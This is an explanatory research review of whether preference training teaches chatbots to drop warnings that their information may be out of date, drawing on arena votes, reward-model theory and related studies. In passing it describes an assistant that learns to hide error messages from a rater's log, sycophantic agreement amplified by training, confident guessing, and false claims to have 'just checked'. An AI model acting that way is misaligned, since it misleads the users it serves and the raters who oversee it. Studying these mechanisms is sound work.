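# Whether preference training rewards chatbots for sounding up to date

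## What the hypothesis says and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. The model learns from a very large collection of writing that ends at some date. Because the world keeps changing after that date, some of what a chatbot writes is out of date, but chatbots only sometimes warn users of this. Preference training, a common method in which people compare two answers to the same question and the model learns to write more answers like the ones they chose, may be one reason the warnings are missing. If people tend to choose the answer that sounds up to date, training on their choices would teach the model to stop mentioning that its information may be old.

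Take an invented case. In December 2026 someone asks a chatbot without web search for the current price of gold. The latest price in the model's training data is $3,300 an ounce, from June 2025. The chatbot might give any of these answers:

- "Gold is trading at $3,300 an ounce."
- "In June 2025, the latest month I have information for, gold was at about $3,300 an ounce. It has probably moved since, so look up a live price."
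- "I've just checked, and gold is at $3,300 an ounce."

The bare figure is a *stale answer*, one that was true once but is now out of date. The dated version gives the same figure with a *staleness disclosure*, a statement that the information may be out of date or that the model cannot see current data. "I've just checked" is a *presence claim*, wording that falsely implies the model is checking, seeing or taking part in something now.

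Sounding current is easy to confuse with sounding present. An answer sounds current when its wording presents a fact as true now, as "is trading at" does. It sounds present when its wording places the chatbot in the present, looking at a price feed or following the news. The bare gold price sounds current but not present, and it would be correct if gold happened to be back at $3,300, whereas the claim to have checked would be false at any price. Readers might like answers that sound current for their confidence and answers that sound present for their apparent diligence, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

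### Why a model may not know how old its information is

Developers usually publish a *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed that a model's knowledge of a given subject or source often stops earlier, and they called the date where it stops the *effective cutoff*. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well several open models predicted the text of each version. The month whose versions a model predicted best is its effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

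Models trained on the Pile, an open dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, best fitted the Wikipedia versions from that month. RedPajama's training data included a 2023 copy, but the model best fitted versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues traced the mismatch to two causes. A fresh crawl of the web contains many old pages, and deduplication software misses near-copies, so several old versions of a page can remain alongside a single new one. In RedPajama's data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents matched versions from before 2023. As an example of the harm, they describe a person who asks a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 for tax advice and gets the 2022 tax code.

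The gap also differs by subject within a single model. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff of Llama 3.3 70B. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested the model with 1,713 questions about news events and found sudden drops in the quality of its answers in February and September 2023. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on US economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021. The benchmarks' different methods may explain part of the difference, but the model's information about inflation is probably still older than its information about the news. A model's knowledge can also run a few months past its stated cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

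Asking a model for its knowledge cutoff is not a reliable way to find it. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, Pęzik and colleagues list the developer's stated cutoff as July 2024, the measured cutoff as September 2023 and the self-reported cutoff as September 2021. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the facts in their controlled set but claimed to know only 38%. Llama 3.3 70B overstated its knowledge instead, and continued to claim knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had collapsed.

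Telling the model today's date doesn't fully help either. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares the year a model states with the year its grammar implies, for instance whether it continues "In 2025 there" with "was" or "will". Putting a date in the prompt changed the stated year as intended in 94.6% of trials, but changed the year implied by the grammar in 1.7%. A chatbot could therefore name the right year and still describe outdated facts in the present tense. A model can also give old information when it has learned newer information. Vietnam reorganized its administrative units in 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (2026) reports that most models that had learned of the reform still answered a plain question with the old units.

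A rival explanation to the hypothesis is that a chatbot may omit a warning simply because nothing in the question or in its training marks the fact as old. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. It relied on outdated, less protective US standards and gave no hint that they might have changed. Preference training may have played no part in that omission.

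### What web search changes

Many chatbots can now look things up, which makes outdated answers rarer. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested seven model configurations on facts that had changed after training. Search raised accuracy on true-or-false checks by 27 to 42 percentage points. But search helps only when the model uses it. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) asked small commercial models of 2025 about facts in that week's news. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the questions, while Mistral Small searched for 20%. Even GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did worse when the question contained no cue such as a year or the word "recent".

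The model then has to read what it finds. Walters and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna, a light OpenAI model, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, answered yes and cited PayPal's site, but Enrique Lores had held the job since 1 March. Across the seven configurations, answers based only on the short previews in the search results were stale 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested harder questions about fast-changing matters and found that search raised GPT-5.4's score from 48.6% to 70.1%. In the two leading systems, the main remaining problem was conflicting pages that misled the model after it had found the right evidence.

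The PayPal answer also shows how search makes the terms above harder to tell apart. A chatbot with search can truthfully say it has just checked and still give an outdated answer, and the citation makes readers less likely to suspect the mistake.

### Useful and needless disclosures

A staleness disclosure is useful when the fact may well have changed and the reader might act on the old version, as with the price of gold. A caveat about training data wastes the reader's time if the question is about gold's chemical symbol. It is also unnecessary for a price that the user has just pasted into the conversation or that the chatbot has just read on a live page.

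Developers try to draw this line themselves. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the standing instructions that the company puts at the start of a conversation. Under these instructions, the model should give its latest information on current news and officeholders, note that it may be outdated and point to web search. It should mention its cutoff only "when relevant". Anthropic's general page on these instructions, *System prompts*, describes the published text as one version, used in some chats with web search turned off.

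A chatbot's disclosures may come from written instructions as well as from training. The hypothesis concerns the loss of useful caveats, so a drop in the total number could be an improvement if only needless ones disappeared.

### How preference training works

A model that has only learned to predict text does not yet answer questions reliably. Developers usually begin with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Preference training* comes next. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of an overused phrase in scientific papers, outline the usual procedure, which runs as follows:

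1. The developer collects two answers to the same prompt.
2. A judge marks one of them as better.
3. The developer repeats this for many prompts and uses the pairs in one of two ways. One is to train a *reward model*, a separate model that learns to score answers as the judges would; the chatbot then writes new answers, and training shifts it toward those with high scores. The other is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly, so that the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.
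4. The result is an updated model, which the developer may train further, for example with rewards for answers that a program can check (RLVR).

Suppose one answer in a pair gives only the gold price, the other also gives the date of that price, and the judge picks the first. One such choice changes the model very little, and the pair doesn't record the judge's reason. Thousands of such choices, on many subjects, could teach the model that caveats about the age of its information lower its score, although no one intended this.

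Some judges are people whom developers recruit to rate answers, as in the open datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. In other datasets, including UltraFeedback and the mixture used to train the open model Tülu 3, the judge is a language model (an *LLM judge*). Ordinary users also judge answers by voting in public "arenas" that show two anonymous answers side by side. Those votes serve mainly to rank models, but a developer who wants a high rank has a reason to train its models to win them.

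Judges respond to presentation as well as content. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite earlier findings that raters favor long answers, lists and bold text, and that preference training makes answers longer. They also found that raters and open reward models favor the construction "rather than", which they suspect has spread for that reason. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports an effect of timing in compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The same stored text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared bit by bit and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters called the instant version less complete and more often called it incorrect, even though the text was identical. These findings don't concern dates or caveats, but they make it plausible that a small matter of presentation, such as a line about old data, could sway a vote.

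### The four links

The hypothesis is a chain, and each link needs its own kind of evidence.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer answers that sound current | Recorded choices of users; experiments on readers |
| Reward models learn that preference | Tests of how reward models and LLM judges score answers that admit limits |
| Optimization against those scores reduces disclosure | Comparisons of a model before and after preference training |
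| Users then meet stale answers without a warning | Measurements of deployed chatbots; individual cases |

DPO trains the chatbot directly on raters' preferences, without a reward model. Theoretical arguments can explain why each step might lead to the next, but they can't establish that it did in any given product. No known study traces the whole chain, from a rater's choice to the chatbot no longer showing a disclosure to users.

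Any link in this chain can fail. Raters might like current-sounding answers while a developer's instructions keep the caveats in place. The last link can also hold when the others fail. In an early test, *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) asked models who held various offices and which teams athletes played for, and 43% of ChatGPT's answers about countries' leaders were out of date. The prompt told the model to answer with the name only. Without that instruction, ChatGPT answered one such question with a disclosure that began "As of my last update in January 2022" and advised the user to consult a reliable news source. The instruction had removed the warning without any change to the model's training. The date in the warning was also slightly off, since OpenAI's documentation put the end of the training data at September 2021.

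## Why raters who cannot check dates might reward undisclosed staleness

Suppose two answers give equally old gold prices, but only one warns the reader by dating its price. A rater who doesn't look up today's price has no sign that the undated price is wrong, and may prefer that answer because it has no warning.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what preference training does when raters see only part of the facts. In its simplest example, an assistant tries to install software and a rater reads the log. The installation fails in two runs, but in one the assistant redirects the error messages so that they don't appear in the log. A rater who takes a log without errors as a good sign prefers that run, and training on this preference teaches the assistant to hide errors.

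More generally, such training favors whatever looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues proved that if the resulting behavior falls short of the truly best behavior, it has at least one of two faults. Either raters overestimate it more than they would the best behavior ("deceptive inflation"), or the system gives up some real performance to make a good impression ("overjustification"). The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. An undated gold price that the rater takes for today's would be deceptive inflation, which in this sense requires no intent to deceive. A false "I've just checked" would be too, if the rater can't see what the model did online.

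The problem disappears if the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the system behaves, a case that Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. A rater who knew that the chatbot takes every gold price from June 2025 would give an undated price no credit for seeming current.

### From choices to scores

Training on choices requires some assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a score, r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

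P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88%, and a lead of 0.26 raises it to only 56%. A reward model learns the scores that best fit the raters' recorded choices. If raters choose the answer without a disclosure slightly more often, the model learns a slightly lower score for disclosure.

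The formula can also convert win rates into a difference in scores, which is the logarithm of the odds of winning. The 0.26 comes from votes analyzed in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025). Answers with a technical disclaimer won 30% of their comparisons and lost 39%, and the logarithm of 39/30, which leaves out ties, is 0.26. Technical disclaimers cover many limits besides old data, so this number is only a proxy for the penalty for disclosing staleness.

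### From scores to a changed model

To keep training from changing the model too much, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the model after SFT. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities of answers differ from the old ones. A small β means a weak penalty and therefore strong training. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact form, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) sets out alongside the Bradley–Terry model:

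new probability = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which uses the same relation in reverse. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The calculation below therefore applies to DPO too, at least in the ideal case.

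Suppose a model discloses the age of its information in 40% of its answers to questions about changing facts, and every answer with a disclosure scores 0.26 less than every answer without one. The odds of disclosure start at 40 to 60, or 0.67, and training multiplies them by exp(−0.26/β).

| β | The odds of disclosure are multiplied by | Share of answers that disclose after training |
|---|---|---|
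| 1 | 0.77 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 5% |

The raters in this example only mildly prefer the answer without the disclosure. In a direct comparison, 44 out of 100 would still choose the answer with it, yet strong training nearly eliminates that answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that under strong training even a small gap in reward can shift a lot of probability.

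These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate what happened to any product. Only the ratio of reward to β matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.1 means little unless we know the scale of the rewards. A real reward model's scale may differ from the one Pasch's votes imply. For instance, raters who often choose carelessly make every gap between rewards look smaller. Real training also has limited data and computing power, and may stop well short of the optimum.

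The effect of training also depends on how often the model disclosed beforehand. At β = 0.1, a model that disclosed in 99% of its answers before training would still disclose in 88% afterwards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the reason in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a study of models' habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Training can only shift probability between kinds of answer that the model already gives, so a trait changes little when nearly all answers have it or nearly none do.

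Shapira and colleagues also show that the average gap in reward reliably predicts the direction of change only when training is weak. When training is strong, the direction depends more on the highest-scoring answers of each kind. Suppose that 95% of disclosing answers score 0.30 below a bare answer, while the other 5%, which perhaps explain where to find a live price, score 0.50 above it. Disclosing answers still score 0.26 lower on average. With weak training (β = 1), disclosure falls to 34%, as before. With strong training (β = 0.1), it rises to 83%, and nearly all of the disclosing answers are the kind that raters like.

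Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on sycophancy. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with open reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then generated several new answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more answers to choose from, the winner became sycophantic more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. The reward gap therefore predicted which way behavior would move, but the experiment didn't measure whether answers disclosed that they might be out of date.

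### A rater who sometimes checks

Some raters do look things up. Let s be the chance that the bare answer is stale, c the chance that the rater checks it, and L the number of points it loses if the rater catches it. On average the bare answer then loses s × c × L. The disclosing answer always loses d, the cost of its caveat. Leaving out the disclosure pays when

s × c × L < d

With the illustrative values s = 0.3, L = 2 and d = 0.26, the bare answer loses 0.6 × c on average, so disclosure scores higher only if raters check more than about 43% of the time. If they check 10% of the time, the bare answer still scores 0.20 higher, and at β = 0.1 disclosure falls from 40% to about 8%. If they check 80% of the time, disclosure rises to about 86%.

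The threshold depends on how likely the fact is to be out of date. A gold price from an earlier year almost certainly is, so s is close to 1, and disclosure raises the expected rating if raters check 13% of the time. For a fact that is out of date only one time in ten, s × L is 0.2, and disclosure doesn't raise the expected rating even if raters check every answer. The incentive to drop the warning is therefore strongest for facts that change slowly, such as who runs a company. These facts need a warning less often, but readers are also less likely to suspect that they are out of date.

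The calculation assumes that a caveat fully excuses an old figure. A rater who checks might still take one point off the disclosing answer, because its price is no use today. Its advantage over the undisclosed answer when raters check would then be one point instead of two, and they would have to check 87% of the time.

A rater can also check only whether an answer is true on the day of the rating. If a company changes its CEO a month later, the rater won't have penalized the bare answer, but the chatbot may keep giving it to users for another year. The value of s in training is therefore likely to be lower than the chance that a later user gets a stale answer. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that a similar gap explains the spread of "rather than". A rater making a single comparison can reward the phrase for sounding careful, but can't tell how tiresome it becomes when it recurs throughout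 a text.

Raters may also penalize wrong answers less than one would expect. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate 18 exchanges with an AI system that gave correct answers, false answers and, in most versions, refusals. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. Refusing some questions also didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate. Readers may be kinder to disclosures than to refusals, since a dated gold price still gives them a rough idea. Still, the result suggests that raters can notice an error without marking it down heavily, especially when they judge how satisfying an answer is.

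### Grading without credit for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that models still state falsehoods confidently after developers have trained them to be helpful and accurate, partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure that the CEO it remembers still holds the job can expect 0.3 points for giving the name and zero for saying "I don't know". Abstaining is never the best response under this rule, whatever the model believes about the correct answer.

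Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded in this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score answers from 1 to 10, but they note that "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains invented facts. Developers who optimize their models for such benchmarks may therefore be teaching them to guess. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search doesn't settle the question.

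They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if its confidence is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it would do better to say it doesn't know.

This incentive comes from the scoring rule, so it would exist even if every reader loved candor, whereas the incentive from raters depends on whether they like caveats, dislike them or don't care. The two arguments also explain different behavior. A test of this kind penalizes a model for withholding an answer, but "In June 2025 gold was at about $3,300, and it has probably moved since" contains one. A grader who looks only for the figure would give it the same mark with or without the caveat. A stricter grader might not, and Kalai and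 colleagues count expressions of uncertainty among the things that such tests fail to credit. A rater who dislikes caveats would mark this sentence down. Grading is therefore the better explanation when a chatbot names a CEO when it should have said it didn't know, while raters' taste better explains why it leaves the date off a figure it would have given anyway.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out errors that depend on context outside the question and answer, such as whether someone who asks about phones means landlines. The day on which someone asks for the gold price is the same kind of context. On a test written in 2024, a stale answer can even be marked correct, because the answer key still lists the CEO of 2024.

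### Where the argument can fail

The argument about raters depends on whether disclosing answers gain or lose reward. If raters value candor and these answers gain 0.26, the same formula raises disclosure from 40% to 90% at β = 0.1. This could realistically happen. Zamaraeva and colleagues think that naming a stronger claim and then declining to make it can read as care and honesty in a single answer, and a good staleness disclosure might make the same impression. Kalai and colleagues also point to earlier findings that preference training reduced some false statements, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so raters' choices can evidently favor the truth when raters recognize it.

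Raters with a search engine and enough time would check more often. That would weaken the incentive to leave out the date, but they still couldn't detect changes that haven't happened yet. Developers can also tell judges what to reward. Under UltraFeedback's definition of honesty, as Zamaraeva and colleagues quote it, models should "express uncertainty", and the LLM judges behind Tülu 3's preference data rated honesty and truthfulness as well as helpfulness. Such a judge might well favor an answer that discloses how old its information is. But an LLM judge without search also has a knowledge cutoff, so it may not detect that a disclosure is needed.

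Training doesn't always amplify a real preference. In the Tülu 3 preference data, containing "rather than" raised an answer's odds of being chosen by about 9%. Under the formula, at β = 0.1, a preference of that size would more than double the odds that the model uses the phrase. But when Zamaraeva and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model write papers at successive stages of its training, the phrase was no more frequent in the final model's papers than in those written after SFT. The test was small and had few instances of the phrase, but it is a reason not to treat the formula as a forecast.

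Finally, the disclosures that disappear may be the needless ones. Suppose the 0.26 is an average over two equally common kinds of question. Disclosure lowers the reward by 0.60 on questions where it is needless and raises it by 0.08 on questions where it is useful. At β = 0.1, disclosure falls from 40% to 0.2% of answers to the first kind and rises from 40% to 60% of answers to the second. The overall rate drops from 40% to 30%, even though no useful disclosures are lost.

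The same distinction makes the problem harder to fix. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement with false beliefs just enough that training no longer makes it more common. The equivalent for staleness would be a reward bonus of 0.26 for every answer that discloses it, which would hold disclosure at 40% in the first example. But applying the bonus to every question would also protect needless caveats. To avoid that, the developer would need software that recognizes both disclosures and the questions that call for them, and the chatbot could learn to exploit the software's mistakes.

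## What users chose when an answer admitted its limits

People's choices between answers determine whether an answer loses reward by admitting that its information is old. Chatbot Arena, a public site now called Arena, collects such choices on a large scale. Visitors compare two answers and can pick one, declare a tie or reject both, after which the site reveals which models wrote them. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that voting is voluntary. The data therefore describe only visitors who choose to vote, who may not resemble chatbot users in general.

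The score gap of 0.26 in the calculations above comes from Pasch's vote counts. Pasch started with 57,477 Arena conversations and kept the 49,938 in which the user asked a single question, so that no vote depended on a later exchange. Pasch sorted the answers into five types.

| Type of answer | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Answers without refusing or adding a disclaimer | Names Paris as the capital of France |
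| Technical refusal | Declines because of its own limits or missing information | Asked for the current gold price, replies that it has no real-time data |
| Technical disclaimer | States such a limit but tries to answer | Can't be sure of Real Madrid's weekend lineup, but suggests one based on past matches |
| Ethical refusal | Declines on legal, moral or safety grounds | Won't explain how to hack a computer |
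| Ethical disclaimer | Raises such a concern but answers | Discourages gambling, then gives a betting formula |

The gold-price refusal comes closest to a staleness disclosure, because the model declines to answer when it lacks current data. The lineup disclaimer is less similar, since even a model with perfect news coverage couldn't know a lineup before the coach picked it.

### How Pasch sorted the answers

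Pasch searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", found them in about 6,700 pairs, and labeled both answers in 1,750 of those pairs by hand. To check the labels, he had GPT-4-turbo label the same 3,500 answers. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 50 of the disagreements were rechecked, the human label was upheld in 49.

Pasch used these labels to train a small language model, RoBERTa, to classify answers into the five types. It correctly classified about 88% of the labeled answers held back for testing, and Pasch then used it to sort all the answers in the 49,938 comparisons.

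The test sample had a higher share of refusals and disclaimers than the full data, where about 87% of answers are normal. If the classifier mistook even 2% of those normal answers for technical disclaimers, the mistakes would make up about 30% of that category. The classifier also reads only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it could miss a line about old data at the end of a long answer. Both errors blur the difference between the answer types, so the true penalty for a disclaimer may be larger than the measured one.

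### What the voters preferred

| Type of answer | Number of answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | n/a |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

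Voters penalized refusals much more than disclaimers, and ethical refusals more than technical ones. The overall win rates overstate how well disclaimers did, because some were compared with outright refusals, which were easy to beat. Ethical disclaimers had a slightly higher overall win rate than normal answers, but won only 27% of the time when compared directly with them.

Raw rates can also mislead because weaker models may add disclaimers more often, and because refusals tend to be short and voters like long answers. Pasch therefore ran a regression that controls for the model that wrote each answer, the answer's length, its similarity to the question, and the same characteristics of the rival answer. With these controls, a technical disclaimer lowered the win rate by 9.8 percentage points and raised the loss rate by 10.6. A technical refusal lowered the win rate by 21.4 points and raised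 the loss rate by 16.2. For comparison, one standard deviation of extra length raised the win rate by 7.9 points.

The penalty for technical disclaimers is only 6 points in the raw rates but larger with the controls. Answers with disclaimers probably had some other advantage that hid part of the penalty, such as being longer or being compared with a refusal.

The penalties for a technical disclaimer change the earlier arithmetic, which is still only an illustration. A normal answer that wins 36% and loses 33% of its comparisons would win about 26% and lose about 44% with the disclaimer. Its score would drop by roughly 0.6, more than twice the 0.26 from the raw counts. With β at 0.5, disclosure would then fall from 40% to 17% of answers under the formula, instead of to 28%.

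Technical refusals won more often when they were closer in meaning to the question, by 2.5 points for each standard deviation of similarity. Extra length had no clear effect. A refusal that mentions gold and explains why its price is missing might therefore do a little better than a stock apology, but it would still usually lose. Pasch left the wording of disclaimers to a separate study.

### What the penalty measures

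None of these numbers shows how users respond specifically when a model admits its information may be out of date, because Pasch's technical categories also cover other limits. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides refusals more finely and lists eight reasons why a model may be unable to do what a user asks, including its knowledge cutoff. A model may also be unable to draw a picture, lack the skill for a calculation, need to see the program the user wants fixed, or have no favorite color. Voters could be much more patient with a model that admits its data is old than with one that can't do a calculation, and Pasch's totals wouldn't show the difference.

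A refusal is also less useful than an answer, even to a voter who values its candor. Someone who asked for the gold price and got none has reason to prefer almost any number. Disclaimers allow a fairer comparison because the model still tries to answer, but its answer is often partial or hypothetical, and length and similarity to the question are crude measures of how much it helped. The 9.8 points may therefore reflect dislike of the caveat, dislike of a weaker answer, or both.

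Nobody recorded whether the competing answer was correct. Suppose one model refuses to give the gold price and the other gives a figure. If the second model has newer training data and the figure is about right, a vote for it is sensible. If the figure is a year old, the same vote rewards a model for giving an outdated figure without saying so. The hypothesis depends on how often the second case occurs, but the data don't distinguish between the two. Controlling for the model doesn't fix this, because it adjusts for a model's average quality and not for its accuracy on the price of gold.

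The votes are also old. The count of 57,477 conversations matches a dataset that Arena's operators released for a 2024 prediction contest, with answers from models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) describes Arena data as a mix of strong models like GPT-4 and many smaller, weaker ones. Few people then expected a chatbot to know the day's prices. Users accustomed to chatbots with web search may see it as a fault when a chatbot says it lacks live data, or they may find a dated figure more helpful than the stock phrases of 2023. Pasch's results don't show which is more likely.

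Later work on Arena votes also hasn't separated admissions that information may be out of date from other admissions. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) modeled how refusals affect which models people choose, but they focused on risky requests. They found that commercial models give better answers but refuse more often, so weaker open models can still attract users with risky questions. Refusing because the model lacks current data, such as a price, is a different problem, since changing the safety policy wouldn't supply the data.

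### Knowledge-cutoff refusals in training data

Votes and ratings can teach a model to stop admitting that its information may be out of date only if some of the answers contain such admissions. No reliable figure exists for how common they are in public training data. Von Recum and colleagues collected 8,650 refusals from public datasets, and eight annotators checked and corrected labels that GPT-4o had proposed. More than half of the refusals came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations between users and chatbots, and most of the others came from datasets of instructions and model answers, such as OpenOrca.

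The researchers found these refusals by starting with known examples and searching for similar answers, so their collection can't show what share of all answers are refusals, let alone refusals that mention a knowledge cutoff. An unbiased count would require several people to label a large random sample, which von Recum and colleagues considered infeasible. Their collection also leaves out the answer with the dated gold price, which includes a warning but isn't a refusal.

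Even their narrow category covers more than outdated knowledge. It includes cases where a model can't name the winner of the 2025 World Series because its last update was in 2023, but also cases where a model declines to forecast the weather in 2050, which newer data wouldn't help it do.

Four people independently labeled 501 of the refusals and seldom combined the knowledge-cutoff label with others, which suggests that such refusals are fairly easy to recognize. They did sometimes confuse these refusals with cases where a fact was old enough to be in the training data but was missing from it. Von Recum and colleagues also trained a lightweight classifier that could be run on Arena's answers to separate cutoff refusals from the rest of Pasch's technical category. The separation would be rough, since the classifier matched the annotators' majority label only 52% of the time across all types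 of refusal.

Their paper also suggests how disclosures could disappear even if no rater dislikes them. Some makers of public training datasets remove refusals because they want models that refuse less than commercial ones do. If their filters also remove statements about missing current data, a model trained on the remaining answers during SFT has fewer disclosures to learn from. A drop in disclosure caused by this filtering could then look like an effect of preference training, which comes after SFT.

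### Which features of an answer predict votes

Pasch decided in advance to look for refusals and disclaimers. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead let a program find the ways in which paired answers differ. They studied seven preference datasets, including two later and larger releases of Arena votes. Their method has three steps:

1. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other for every pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns 32 features that account for these differences. A typical pair differs in about four of them.
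2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "refuses user's request". The researchers keep only descriptions that also fit other pairs.
3. A regression estimates how well each feature predicts the choice, after allowing for length.

Several of the features concern uncertainty or limits. Each change below is the difference between an answer's predicted win rate when it has the feature and when the rival answer has it.

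| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing, including disclaimers | −21 |
| Arena | Asks questions or gives context or caveats before answering | −4 |
| Arena | Claims it can provide images instead of stating that it can't | −3 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
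| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | Refers to being an AI and to its abilities or limits | −20 |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public collection of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. PRISM participants talked with 21 models, often about contested subjects such as abortion and religion. LLM judges made the choices in the Tülu 3 mixture.

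A change of −21 points means that a cautiously framed answer would win about 40% of the time against an otherwise equal one. On the scale of scores, the gap is about 0.43, which falls between the raw and adjusted figures from Pasch's data. But "cautious framing" is again a broad feature that also includes hypotheticals and views attributed to other people. A voter might dislike those but accept a date next to a price.

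People in PRISM disliked answers that offered uncertainty in place of substance, but they also disliked definitive opinions where uncertainty or neutrality was possible, so the two results do not show a simple dislike of uncertainty. Neither result predicts how people would judge a dated gold price with a warning, because that answer contains both a figure and a caution. The PRISM conversations were also mostly about values, where a firm opinion can offend people in a way that a firm gold price does not.

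No feature in any of the seven datasets concerns missing real-time access or a knowledge cutoff, but admitting these limits could still affect votes. With only 32 features per dataset, the method can easily miss something rare. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers. This may have excluded many questions about prices and officeholders, for which it matters most that a chatbot says its information may be out of date.

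The claim to provide images is the closest in the table to a presence claim, since the model usually lacks that ability. Voters did not favor answers that made the claim. However, they could see whether a picture had appeared, which isn't possible with a false "I've just checked". An effect of 3 points is also small, and only seven of the 22 Arena features were statistically significant predictors of votes.

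### Why a mere correlation can still matter

All these studies are observational, so people may reject answers with disclaimers for some other reason, such as the answers being vague. That would seriously weaken the conclusion that people dislike candor. It would matter less for the hypothesis about training because, as Movva and colleagues note, a model can learn from a feature that accompanies rejected answers whether or not the feature caused the rejection.

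Movva and colleagues' clearest example concerns environmental sustainability rather than uncertainty. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that stressed sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Three quarters of the annotators described their politics as center or left, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. The rejected answers typically raised sustainability unprompted, for example by recommending rented clothes to someone who wanted ideas for a formal outfit. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could also penalize such answers when sustainability is important to the question. Similarly, if most caveats about old data appear in answers that don't need them, and those answers lose, a reward model might penalize the caveats even on questions about current prices.

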